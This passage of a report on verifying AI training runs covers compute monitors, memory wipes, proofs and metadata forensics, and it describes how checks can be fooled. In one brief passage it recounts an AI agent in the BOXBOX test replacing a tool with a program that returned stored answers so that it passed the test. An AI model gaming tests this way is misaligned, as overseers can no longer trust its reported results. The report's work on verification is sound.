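The monitor divides the signal into five-second windows and computes 25 features of each, which describe the signal's shape rather than its size. An isolation forest, a collection of 500 decision trees that split the data at random, then scores each window. Unusual windows separate from the rest after fewer splits, so they get higher scores. Kimpson fitted the forest only to declared work, so a high score means a window looks unlike that work.

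A second set of recordings, also of declared work, fixes the threshold τ. The monitor flags a window x if its score s(x) exceeds τ, where

τ = the 95th percentile of the scores in the second set.

An alarm starts when the monitor flags three of five consecutive windows and ends after five unflagged windows in a row. The two sets of recordings together form the reference.

With a complete reference, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, however the training was disguised. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, in declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

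The false-alarm figure is less informative than it sounds, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours. It generated text for only about half an hour, and seeing no alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour. The detection figure also includes 47 episodes that began while an earlier alarm was still active, whereas the median delay covers only episodes that set off a new alarm.

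Kimpson then introduced faults into the reference. When both sets of recordings contained only text generation, the check raised an alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, the obvious failure mentioned earlier.

In a slightly different setup, Kimpson again fitted the forest only to text generation, but included idle time in the recordings that set the threshold. The forest scored idle time as highly unusual because it had not been fitted to it, and these scores raised the threshold τ from 0.569 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on the declared work. Reading prompts was missing from both sets of recordings, which would normally have caused constant alarms, but its scores fell below the higher threshold. An incomplete reference can therefore make a monitor miss what it should detect, with no alarms to reveal the fault, even if nobody cheats.

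Including training in the reference recordings also made the check fail silently. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold reduced detection to zero in the hardest case, where training ran beside inference with no limit on either. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the recordings' scores, so it reaches the scores of training once training makes up about 5% of the recordings. When Kimpson instead added training to the recordings used to fit the forest, a 7% share made the monitor miss all ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

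References also go out of date. In an exploratory test, a check using a reference based on about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of text-generation windows from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run. A reference taken from elsewhere can be worse. Kimpson fitted two versions of a classifier by Gargiulo and Kulp to their published recordings, then applied both to the new recordings. One version detected all three runs in which training ran beside inference, but labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of prompt reading but missed one of the three runs entirely.

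The experiment does not show that the method would work in a real data centre. It used one GPU, one small model and three kinds of declared work, whereas a commercial operator might have to declare many more. At one false alarm per 8.8 GPU-hours, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 an hour. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor, and Kimpson did not test the disguise that was most effective in earlier studies, a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. That disguise had cut the detection rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to 43%.

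The sensor did not measure the current that the GPU draws through its motherboard slot, and it had no filter to keep high-frequency noise from distorting the readings. The distortion was negligible during training but could have been up to 13 times as strong as the signal when the GPU was idle. A different sensor might therefore have produced a different threshold.

### Unmonitored links and clocks that disagree

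Network taps cover only the cables they are on. If the two sides overlook a cable, the declared traffic still matches its hashes and the check passes. A tap that stops working is easier to notice, because its hashes stop arriving.

Random sampling does not help with an overlooked cable. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, if a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges will find at least one false record with probability

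1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1% of records are false, a verifier who makes 3,200 challenges has a 96% chance of finding at least one. But the verifier has no hashes to challenge for traffic on an untapped cable, so no number of challenges will detect it.

An honest prover can fail the check if its clock differs from the verifier's. The taps in Cankaya's design do not timestamp their hashes, because a dishonest tap could hide information in the last digits, so the prover and the verifier each record when a hash arrives. The prover may then state, for example, that the traffic between two times contains a particular file. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes an upper limit of 200 million packets a second. At that rate, a difference of one millisecond between the clocks shifts the position by 200,000 packets, and the prover could hand over the wrong stretch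 of data. Numbering the hashes avoids this problem.

In compute accounting, a clock error may go unnoticed. If the verifier starts counting an hour late, the cluster in the hypothetical case could perform 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP that the verifier would not ask about.

### Memory that a wipe leaves out

Some verification proposals would wipe a cluster's memory from time to time to erase the results of any undeclared work. *Memory Wipes* reports early tests of this idea by Amodo Design, an engineering company that also provided the GPU for Kimpson's experiment.

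The verifier sends a seed, from which the prover's machine computes enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and sets a time limit for each answer. Each value is a hash that depends on earlier hashes, so a machine that had used the space for something else would have to recompute a long chain of them. The method is secure if

q < γ,

where q is the number of hashes the machine can compute within the time limit and γ is the smallest number it needs to recompute a missing value.

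On a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, the program wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory, plus an attached drive. The remaining memory held the operating system and the wiping program. Amodo Design expects to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped on large servers, but has not yet worked out how to include the GPU drivers.

Disks can make wiping a machine much slower. Amodo Design wrote data to a one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gibibytes, and filling the drive took an hour and 35 minutes. Scaling up from its tests, the company estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks and could take more than 24 hours with them.

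If an inspectorate chose the 43-minute version, the wipe would pass, but 15 terabytes of disk could still hold several large checkpoints. Network switches also have memory, which the company does not yet know how to wipe. Wiping devices one after another would also let the prover keep data by moving it from one device to the next.

A time limit that is too long can let a cheating machine pass, and one that is too short can make honest machines fail. In Amodo Design's calculation for working memory, the processor computes 40.9 million hashes a second and the limit is one millisecond, so it can compute 40,900 hashes (q) in that time. This is well below γ, which is 65,536, so a cheating machine can't recompute a missing value in time. If the limit were two milliseconds, q would rise to 81,800 and a cheating machine could recompute the value, while honest machines would still pass. Amodo Design's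 first analysis left out part of the requirement that the values be hard to recompute, and the company later had to correct its wiping times.

### Proofs with missing constraints

Coverage can also be incomplete in a purely mathematical check. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Cankaya suggests that such proofs could eventually replace replay in a secure facility, if the technology matures. To prove that it carried out a computation, the prover first needs a circuit, a set of constraints that the numbers in the computation must satisfy. The proof shows that the prover has numbers that satisfy every constraint, but not that the constraints describe the whole computation.

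A common operation in neural networks, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For an input x and an output y, three constraints are enough to describe it:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0.

If the input x to ReLU is 3, only the output y = 3 satisfies all the constraints. Without the constraint y ≥ x, y = 0 is also acceptable, so the proof system would accept a calculation in which ReLU had turned 3 into 0. An honest prover always supplies the correct value, so tests on honest work would never reveal the omission. A constraint that should not be there is easier to notice because it makes the system reject correct computations.

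One such omission affected Tornado Cash, a service for anonymous cryptocurrency payments. In 2019 its developers announced that a circuit they relied on calculated a hash but did not force the output to equal it. An attacker could have forged proof of a deposit and withdrawn other people's money, and the developers used the flaw themselves to move the funds to safety. Circuits for training a large model would be far bigger, so there would be more places to leave something out.

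### Tests before a regime relies on the check

Cankaya argues that a verification system must be tested to identify typical false alarms and their causes. The simplest test is to run the whole procedure on training runs that both sides know to be honest. The test should cover every type of chip and software the regime will encounter, and include saving the records, storing them for months and replaying them on the verifier's cluster.

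A few successful runs are weak evidence that false alarms are rare. If false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, a test of t hours with no false alarms rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/t per hour. To show that a monitor like Kimpson's causes less than one false alarm per GPU per month, inspectors would need about 2,160 GPU-hours without one, which would take about 22 hours with 100 GPUs.

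Checking honest runs reveals faults that make the check fail wrongly, but finding faults that make it pass wrongly requires putting deliberate errors in some records. The people operating the check should not know in advance which records contain these errors. The following tests would cover the faults described above.

| Planted error | Response of a working check |
|---|---|
| One changed number in a saved file | The hash does not match. |
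| A checkpoint hashed without its optimizer state | The segment that starts there fails. |
| A false result given to the comparison program | The program reports a difference. |
| A test message sent through each cable in turn | A matching hash arrives every time, at the same time on both sides' clocks. |
| A block of memory kept back during a wipe | Challenges to that block fail. |
| A wrong intermediate value in a zero-knowledge proof | The verifier rejects the proof. |
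| Short bursts of training during declared inference | The monitor raises an alarm. |

The planted errors must not be too easy to detect. In Kimpson's experiment, when idle time had raised a monitor's threshold, a simple test with openly run training exposed the fault because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the windows, compared with 100% for the working monitor. But when 18 windows of training had raised the threshold, the monitor still flagged over 99% of open training while missing the training that ran beside inference. Kimpson therefore recommends test cases that resemble declared work as closely as the hidden work they stand for does.

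When inspectors calibrate a monitor, they should hold back some recordings of every declared workload, then test the monitor on them. Kimpson's test day included no prompt reading, so the false-alarm rate for that workload remains unknown. Inspectors also have to watch the operator make the reference recordings, to be sure that no training takes place, and should spread the recordings over several days.

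These tests need repeating after every software change. An update can change the order of additions in a replay, how a GPU's current varies over time, or the way a server divides data into packets. It can also change the verifier's comparison program. A check that worked before the update may then reject honest runs or accept every run.

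## How can a verifier recognise false metadata?

A commitment does not make a record true. If the metadata gives a learning rate of 0.0003 but the developer trained at 0.0006, the file will still match its hash.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, distinguish the integrity of stored data from the correctness of the computation. Matching hashes show that the records have not changed since they were hashed, but only recomputation can show that the training steps lead from one recorded state to the next. Their system, AFTUNE, is for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to inspect. After checking the hashes, it recomputes sampled pieces of the run, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. It does this in a protected part of a processor that the provider is assumed to be unable to tamper with. Recording the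 evidence for a 14-billion-parameter model added 11–28% to the training time, depending on the size of the pieces.

The provider computes the hashes itself, so the customer needs some other reason to believe them. Each piece takes its inputs from neighbouring pieces, and this chain ends at the base model and the training data, neither of which the provider can choose to suit the job. The provider must publish the base model's hash before it has a contract with the customer, and the customer supplies the training data along with the hyperparameters.

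The developer chooses the starting weights, the data and the settings, and then reports them. Recomputation can show only that these reports are consistent with one another. To find out whether they are true, the verifier has to check them against something the developer doesn't control.

Replay also tests only the metadata that the calculation uses. A false seed, dataset or learning rate normally changes the weights, so replay can detect it, but a false date or chip serial number doesn't affect the calculation, so every segment would still reproduce. An honest mistake in either kind of metadata can look like a lie. The mistakes described below are plausible but undocumented, because no verification regime has operated long enough to count them.

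### Starting weights and seed

A developer might claim that a run started from fresh random weights when it continued from an earlier model. This would hide the computation and data that went into the earlier model. Replay alone does not expose the false claim, because the verifier takes the first checkpoint as given. Choi and colleagues point out that statistical tests of whether the starting weights look random are too loose to show whether the claim is true.

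They therefore take the choice away from the developer. Shavit's proposed rule, under which every run starts from weights generated from a short seed, still leaves open who picks the seed. Choi and colleagues derive it from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, H is a hash function, and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The developer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. Public random generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The verifier needs only the hashes of the items to repeat the calculation, and it rejects the transcript if the first checkpoint doesn't match.

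Changing one bit of one document produces a completely different seed, so an honest developer would fail this check after removing a duplicate, saving a text file in another encoding or listing the files in a different order. A new version of the random generator could also cause a failure. In all these cases, the verifier would see a total mismatch, just as if the run had started from an old model.

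Two further checks could distinguish between the explanations. If the developer made a clerical mistake, restoring the original files or software should produce the right weights. The verifier can also run the first checkpoint on ordinary text. A model with fresh random weights can't predict text better than chance, so if the checkpoint predicts well, someone has already trained it.

Fine-tuning runs legitimately start from trained weights. The first checkpoint of such a run should match a published model or the final checkpoint of an earlier declared run.

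### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

A developer may list training data that it never used, for instance to claim credit for safety training, or leave out data that it did use. It may also list the data in the wrong order, which matters because repeating a run depends partly on using the same order.

Choi and colleagues test these claims using an effect that they believe nobody had documented before: a language model briefly memorises the data it has just trained on. They measure memorisation of an item d by a model with weights W as

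M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d).

If the average loss on held-out text is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, M is 0.2, so the model does better on d than on comparable text it has never seen. The held-out items are the last ones in the random order, which prevents the developer from picking them.

If the record is true, M for each segment's data should peak at the checkpoint that ends the segment, then fade. Choi and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models whose data order is public.

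On average, memorisation peaked at the matching checkpoint. The pattern disappeared when a GPT-2 run was compared with the wrong data order, and it was clearer in larger models. Near the end of training, when a low learning rate means each item changes the weights less, the pattern was faint in the smallest Pythia model but still clear in the largest.

To test the declared order, the verifier finds the median rise in M at a given checkpoint for a random sample of the whole dataset. It then counts how many items from the segment just before that checkpoint had a rise above the median. If the declared order is false, about half should. If 65 of 100 items do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.2%. The verifier can pool the counts from all checkpoints, so it needs only a few items from each.

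The test shows whether the model was trained on an item in the right segment, but not where in the segment. Suppose that after a restart, a developer's data-loading software delivers some batches in a different order from the one it logged. The record would probably pass the memorisation test but would fail an exact replay. This combination suggests a small error in the record rather than an invented dataset.

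### Missing and undeclared data

Data that the developer listed but never used should look to the model like held-out data. Choi and colleagues use this to estimate how much of a segment's declared data could be missing. The verifier ranks the held-out items by how much M rose at the checkpoint and finds the cut-off for the lowest tenth. It then calculates

λ = (share of declared items below the cut-off) / (share of held-out items below it).

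If 5% of the declared items and 10% of the held-out items are below the cut-off, λ is 0.5. At most half of the declared data can be missing from training, because a larger missing share would put more than 5% of the declared items below the cut-off.

In the GPT-2 tests, Choi and colleagues left out 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data and sampled 1% of the items. Across 20 random samples, λ consistently distinguished honest segments from those with missing data, even when only 5% was missing. But λ is an estimate of an upper limit on the missing share, and in some cases it was below the true share. A high value gives the verifier a reason to replay the segment, but it doesn't prove that anything is missing. An honest developer could get a high value if a filter removed duplicates or very long documents after the developer had hashed the list.

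Undeclared data is harder to find, because the verifier has no items to test. Choi and colleagues instead look at how far the weights moved during each segment. Adding 50% more web text to one GPT-2 segment made the weights move visibly further than in neighbouring segments. Adding only 5% more data had the same effect when the data was code from GitHub, which differed from the rest of the training data. Replaying the suspicious segments confirmed that they didn't match the record.

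If a developer added data throughout the run, the whole curve would rise and no single segment would stand out. The verifier therefore also replays some randomly chosen segments to find out how far the weights should have moved. Unusual movement can also have innocent causes, such as the software training on the same batch twice after a restart.

Small additions can escape all these tests, so passing them can't show that a model never saw a particular copyrighted book or that nobody inserted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a specific input).

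### What the tests cost and leave out

Choi and colleagues put the cost of their new tests at 1.3% of the original training compute. The verifier calculates the loss on four samples, each equal to 1% of the data, and calculating a loss takes about a third of the computation of training on the same item:

4 × 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%.

This doesn't include replaying suspicious segments. For the hypothetical run of 10^25 FLOP, the tests alone would occupy the trusted cluster of 100 chips for about 39 days. Replaying 13 of the 1,000 segments would take as long, but the tests cover every segment. Smaller samples would take less time, and the memorisation pattern was sometimes still visible with 0.1% of the data, especially in the larger models.

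All the experiments used language models with at most a billion parameters, far smaller than the models a regulator would worry about. The trend with size is encouraging, but Choi and colleagues say the effect needs testing on other architectures, data types and training methods. Models that see the same data many times, as image models often do, may need different tests. The protocol doesn't cover several models trained together. The experiments also didn't test false hyperparameters or combinations of different false claims.

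Researchers have shown that early proof-of-learning records can be forged. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) concluded in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* that proving or disproving the original scheme's security requires solving open problems in learning theory. Choi and colleagues don't claim to have proved their own tests secure, and present them as a first proposal for others to attack and improve.

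### Why reinforcement learning is different

Committing to a fixed dataset before training works because the developer doesn't yet know the order of the data or what the weights will be at any step, so it can't choose items to have a particular effect on the weights at a particular moment. If it later swaps an item, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the data.

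The method also works for data that arrives in instalments. The developer hashes each new dataset before training on it and derives a new seed from the hash. Each instalment must be large enough that the developer can't search through the possible orders for a favourable one.

In reinforcement learning, the training data consists of the model's own answers, which a program or a person has scored. The data for step 500 depends on the weights after step 499, so the developer can't commit to a hash of it in advance. The developer can commit only once it knows the current weights, which early commitment was meant to prevent.

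A developer could still commit to the prompts, the scoring program and the seed used to generate answers. The verifier could then load a recorded checkpoint, generate some of the answers again and compare them with the record. But the model would have to give identical answers on the verifier's machines, and ensuring this slows inference. If the scores came from people, or the model used live websites, the verifier might be unable to repeat the process.

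Shavit suggests that a rule could depend on the fraction of training steps that used reinforcement learning, or on how much computation went into reinforcement learning for writing code. To enforce such a rule, regulators would most need reliable records of reinforcement learning, the type of training where early commitment works least well.

### Hyperparameters

A false learning rate changes the size of every replayed update. In one step of plain gradient descent, declaring a rate 10% above the true one makes the replayed update 10% longer than the recorded one. Relative to the average length of the two updates, the error is 0.1/1.05, or about 9.5%, so the segment fails if the tolerance is below that. A false batch size or optimizer setting would also change the replayed updates, although some settings have much smaller effects.

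Honest developers can easily describe a learning rate incompletely, because it usually changes during training. In the GPT-2 experiment, it rose to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 steps and then gradually fell to a tenth of that. If the record contained only the peak value, segments near the peak might pass, but a replay of the last steps would use a rate ten times too high. The failures would occur where the true rate was far from the peak, and adding the schedule to the metadata would make all the segments pass.

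However, a successful correction does not prove good faith, because a developer that had lied about the learning rate could also make the replay pass by supplying the true one. The commitment preserves the original figure, so investigators can ask who entered it and whether it made a forbidden run look legal.

Manual changes during training are another likely source of false metadata. An engineer may lower the learning rate for a few hours after a sudden rise in the loss and forget to log the change. Replay would expose this only if the audit sampled a segment from those hours.

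### Dates

A developer might backdate a run to before a rule took effect, or claim it took place in a month when the chips were otherwise idle. Publishing a hash of the record proves that the record existed by the publication date, but the training could have happened years earlier.

To establish the earliest date a run could have started, the verifier has to make the run depend on something nobody could have known before that date. For example, the verifier could issue a random number on the day the developer registers the run, and the developer could use it as r in the seed formula above. The starting weights would then depend on that number, so training from those weights could not have started before it was issued. Together with the date of the final hash, this would confine the run to a known period.

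Shavit's snapshots of the weights in a chip's memory could provide dates within that period. If the chip sends a hash of each snapshot to a server that the verifier trusts, the server's clock provides a date that the developer did not write. There is no such independent record if the chip stores the hashes itself.

Wrong dates are common in ordinary computer records. Copying a file can reset its date, and two systems may use different time zones. A time-zone error shifts every entry by the same amount, so it is fairly easy to recognise. An unlogged pause is harder to interpret, because the start and end dates are correct but the chips spent less time training than those dates suggest.

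### Hardware

An exact replay may show that the declared type of chip is wrong, but it can't distinguish between two chips of the same type. A developer could therefore list 10,000 chips that it has registered and train on others of the same type.

Shavit's random inspections could expose false metadata. The inspector compares the chip's serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip, with the number on the register, and reads the hashes of the chip's weight snapshots. The developer has to keep the snapshots and hand over the one that matches each hash. If its weights fit the declared run at that point, the chip took part in the run.

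A chip without a snapshot proves much less. At Shavit's average of one random snapshot every ten days, the chance that a given chip takes none during the 29 days of the hypothetical run is

e^(−0.1 × 29) ≈ 5.5%.

About 550 of the 10,000 chips would therefore have no snapshot from the run even if all 10,000 had worked on it throughout. An inspector who treated the missing snapshots as evidence of a false hardware list would accuse an honest developer.

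The list can also be wrong because technicians replace failing chips during a run and don't update the inventory. Maintenance records, and snapshots from both the old and the new chip, would support that explanation. A developer that lost the stored copy of a snapshot would have weaker evidence, because the hash on the chip would prove that the snapshot existed but not what it contained.

### Where one run ends and the next begins

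If a rule applies above 10^25 FLOP, a developer could report a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP as two runs of half that size. Each half might reproduce perfectly, but the starting weights would reveal the split, because the second run would begin with a trained model instead of the random weights that its seed should produce.

A developer might also split a run by accident, for instance if its software opens a new log with a new run number after every restart. In other cases, the developer and the verifier may agree on what happened but disagree about how to classify it. For example, they may disagree about whether several months of fine-tuning belong to the original run. Replaying the training cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how the rule defines a run.

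The opposite claim is that parts of two runs are a single run, which can hide the data used in the first part of the second run. Choi and colleagues simulated a record that switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights appeared to move much further at that point than in any neighbouring segment. The memorisation test also showed a sharp break, as models after the switch had memorised recent data from their own run but not the data that the record listed before the switch.

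This second trace helps a verifier tell whether a single failed segment reflects a hardware error or an invented link between two stretches of training (the ambiguity discussed under faulty chips). The model should still show memorisation of data from before the failure if the cause was a hardware error that did no serious damage, but not if the later training came from a separate run.

An unlogged return to an earlier checkpoint could produce a less complete break. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run found a problem at checkpoint 412, went back to checkpoint 405 and continued from there. If the record left out the return, the weights would seem to jump after checkpoint 412. The later weights would show no memorisation of the data between the two checkpoints, but they should still show some memorisation of data from before checkpoint 405. Memorisation fades with time, so the verifier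 would need to test data from shortly before that checkpoint. Nobody has yet published a test of whether the method can make this distinction reliably.

### Training Witnesses: a record of every update

The methods so far rely on checkpoints that may be hundreds or thousands of steps apart. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a signed record of every update, produced during training. Liu and Sharma designed it to let researchers check one another's claims, but it also covers several of the fields a regulator would need.

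The record is a chain in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. The first entry contains a timestamp, a random number used for that run only, and hashes of the starting state and of the function that performs each training step. Every update then adds an entry in the following way:

1. The system records short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state, and a hash of the batch of data.
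2. The training software performs the update, and the system records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. A random number derived from these entries decides whether to check the update. In the tests, the probability was 1%.
4. If the update is chosen, the system immediately repeats it with the committed training function and compares the results.

The trainer commits to the result before learning whether the system will check it. The check happens while the old weights are still in memory, so nobody has to store a full checkpoint for a later replay. Anyone verifying the run afterwards mainly has to check the chain and its signatures.

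Hashing billions of weights after every update would be slow, so the system first multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q with far fewer columns, then hashes the smaller product θQ. Liu and Sharma prove that, except with negligible probability, a change confined to a few weights will alter this product. The hash after one update must also equal the hash before the next, which prevents the trainer from inserting an undeclared update between two recorded ones.

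This addresses the main weakness of the memorisation tests. The verifier doesn't need to know what the undeclared data was, because training on it produces an update that doesn't match the declared batch. If k updates are false and the system checks each with a probability of 1%, it detects at least one with probability

1 − 0.99^k.

A single false update would have a 99% chance of escaping the replay check, but the probability of detection rises to 63% for 100 false updates and 95% for 300. In a run of 18,000 steps, like the GPT-2 run above, 300 is fewer than 2% of the updates. Liu and Sharma inserted, removed and replaced training data in their experiments, and the detection rates closely matched the theory.

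The tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the work split between two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. This arrangement had the lowest overhead because the system could copy data while the GPUs were waiting for each other. It is not yet known whether the overhead would stay this low with thousands of chips.

The chain also contains hashes of short stretches of the training text. A verifier who has a document can check whether the same sequence of tokens appears anywhere in the recorded data, so the system can support claims that the developer did or did not use that document. For reinforcement learning, the chain could record each batch as it appears, without the developer committing to the whole dataset in advance. This would fix which answers the developer trained on, but it wouldn't prove that the model had generated them.

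The verifier cannot check several other fields from the chain alone. For example, it may receive only a hash of the training function, which shows that the function stayed the same but not what learning rate it contained. To check the learning rate, a regulator would have to see the function itself, perhaps on a trusted cluster. Dates are easier to check because the system normally sends the record to the verifier during training, so the verifier can note when each part arrives.

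Restarts could be a problem for honest developers. The security proof assumes that the verifier rejects any run the developer aborts, since a developer could otherwise keep restarting until the random checks missed its false updates. But hardware failures can interrupt large runs every few hours. A regime would need a way to resume an interrupted chain from its last valid entry without giving the developer a new set of random checks.

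The proof also assumes that the trainer cannot forge the output of the program that signs the record. In the practical version, that program runs on the trainer's own computer, with its secret keys hidden in deliberately obscure code. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and it may be reasonable for a public ranking of research models. But a state hiding a training run would have much more time and money to break the program, and full control of the machine it runs on. A stronger version would use cryptographic proofs of the program's execution, but the reported speeds are for the version with hidden keys.

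## Can a workload reproduce and still be misrepresented?

A record can contain the correct seeds and dates and still misdescribe the work. Suppose a data centre declares that a job answered customers' questions. The verifier replays a sample, gets the same output and passes the job. But the operator may have used the answers to train a new model, entered the job in its accounts twice, or obtained the output with far less computation than it declared.

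Baker and colleagues say a declaration must be faithful and unique, terms they take from Choi and colleagues. It is faithful if running the declared workload gives the claimed results. It is unique if nobody could in practice have produced a faithful declaration without running that workload. Replay tests only faithfulness. To establish uniqueness, a verifier needs further constraints, such as random starting weights and memorisation tests. Baker and colleagues list 14 such constraints and say it is unclear which would be sufficient.

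This limitation affects some proposed treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, three of which include rerunning declared workloads.

### Training declared as inference

If a rule restricts training but not inference, labeling a forbidden training job as inference can make it look legal. However, training and inference leave different traces. Only training changes the model's weights, and when many chips train one model, they have to pool their gradients regularly, which moves large amounts of data between them.

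Baker and colleagues propose that the prover declare whether each job is training or inference, and where in memory it keeps the weights, the training data and the users' data. Software on the chips, or taps on the cables between them, would record whether the data moved as the declaration implies. They warn against looking only at what leaves the cluster, because a harmless-looking file could contain a model's weights. But nobody yet knows how to use the traffic between chips to verify that a cluster ran the declared code and nothing else.

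The verifier may also discover hidden training later, when someone uses the model. Another constraint requires every model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history. If a replay of declared inference loads weights that no declared run produced, the verifier knows that a training run was not declared. This could happen months after the violation, or never if the model runs only on chips the verifier doesn't know about.

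Reinforcement learning makes it unclear whether to label a workload training or inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a large part of it is inference, and concludes that restricting communication between servers, a common proposal for ruling out training, might do little to slow reinforcement learning. A job that generates answers for reinforcement learning is inference, so it would reproduce if declared as inference. Whether the declaration is false depends on what the developer does with the answers, so a rule has to say whether generating training data counts as training.

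### Training declared as non-AI computing

Operators can also use AI chips to run physics simulations or search for new drugs. Baker and colleagues' simplest solution is to move this work to ordinary processors. The operator could instead do the task with a neural network, so that the usual checks for AI workloads apply. Neither option will suit every user, since some calculations would be too slow on ordinary processors and others need more precision than a neural network gives.

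If the work stays as it is, the verifier can replay a simulation from one saved state to the next, or repeat the analysis of a random sample of drug candidates. It can also classify the job from its code, its data movements or the layout of the cluster. For work that isn't sensitive, the operator could show the verifier everything.

Each type of scientific software may need its own replay procedure, and the most secret work would be the hardest to check. Physical sensors may also fail to show whether a workload was misrepresented. In the GPU current experiment, Kimpson found that non-AI work and openly run training scored in the same narrow range.

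### One workload counted more than once

When an operator enters one job in its accounts twice, both entries reproduce because the calculation they describe did take place, though only once. If an experiment of 10^24 FLOP ran once but appears three times, the declared total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP too high, and undeclared work of that size could go unnoticed.

Baker and colleagues propose searching for identical or nearly identical entries and allowing only a few. They reason that an efficient operator would save a result and reuse it instead of repeating the calculation.

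However, honest developers also repeat work, such as when they rerun an experiment with a new seed to see how much the results vary or redo training steps after a crash. A strict limit on repeats would cause false alarms, while a generous one could allow false claims. The verifier also has to decide how similar two entries must be to count as duplicates.

Under another proposed constraint, the verifier would supply a random value for each job, and the job's output would have to depend on it. Besides helping to date the job, this could distinguish real repeats from copied entries, since two real runs with different values would give different outputs.

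### Operations that were unnecessary or never ran

A single entry can also overstate the work done. If the declared program contains calculations that don't affect the result, a replay gives the recorded output whether or not the original run included them. Someone may also be able to predict a model's output without running the whole model. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites research in which a "hollow" model passed zero-knowledge proofs of inference using little compute.

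To detect predicted outputs, Baker and colleagues would require the replay to reproduce the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. An operator that skipped the layers would not have these numbers.

Unused calculations are harder to detect, and Baker and colleagues consider them the most challenging kind of inflated claim. They suggest using a compiler and an AI model trained on code to look for them. Legitimate programs contain some waste too. Many pad short documents with meaningless tokens, for example, so that every item in a batch has the same length. The verifier would have to decide how much waste is normal.

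The verifier could also compare the model's performance with scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that predict how performance improves with more computation, data and parameters. If a model declared as trained with 10^25 FLOP performs like one trained with a third of that, much of the declared computation may never have happened, or it may have been wasted on poor data or badly chosen settings. Scaling laws are imprecise and may not hold for unusual models, so a poor result is a reason to look more closely at the run but doesn't prove that the declaration was false.

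A program might even return a stored answer. *BOXBOX* (2026), in which AI agents try to make software faster, describes an example from ordinary software. The agent had to speed up a tool that produces statistics about source code, and the test was to scan the code of the Linux operating system. In adversarial testing, the agent replaced the tool with a program that just returned the correct statistics for Linux. The program passed that test but failed when the verifier asked it to scan different code.

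One of Baker and colleagues' constraints is that changing the weights, the data or the training algorithm must have the expected effect. After replaying a training segment with the recorded data, a verifier can check this for the data by running the same program on a different batch. If the weights still end up at the recorded checkpoint, the program did not calculate them from the data.

### When the verifier can read the program

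A verifier that can read the replayed program can see which model it loads, what it calculates and whether it changes the weights. But a developer can write code that is hard to understand, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding what any given program does. A practical check therefore has to restrict how developers write their programs.

Baker and colleagues suggest that training code should have a fixed structure:

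Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ), with gᵢ = ∇L(Wᵢ, Xᵢ)

Here Wᵢ stands for the weights before step i, Xᵢ for the batch of data and gᵢ for the gradient of the loss L. The function u computes the change to the weights from the gradients so far. Adam and other common optimizers have this form.

The verifier runs each part separately and controls what passes between them. The part that updates the weights receives only gradients, so it can't copy finished weights from a file. The verifier can also calculate the gradients with its own software and check that they match. It can then concentrate on the forward pass, the part of the code that computes the model's output.

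This is easier than searching a program for every possible hidden function. The verifier only needs to know how the code behaved on the inputs that the declared run used, so it can test a sample of those inputs. But the restricted version may be slower than the original, and the developer would then have to submit both. The verifier would estimate the computing time from the original and check that the two versions give similar results.

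Baker and colleagues also suggest formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code behaves in a certain way. This is reliable but may require developers to write their software in a very restrictive form. An AI model could inspect the code instead, though it might miss something.

They propose similar checks for the training data:

| Check | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Compare the frequency of tokens with that of ordinary text, code or images | Rare languages and new kinds of synthetic data also look unusual |
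| Trace a sample of the data to a public dataset, a supplier or the program that generated it | The source may itself have been manipulated |
| Test how well an existing model predicts the data | A low score may only mean that the data is new |
| Have an AI model look for suspicious features | The verifier must stop the prover from copying this model |

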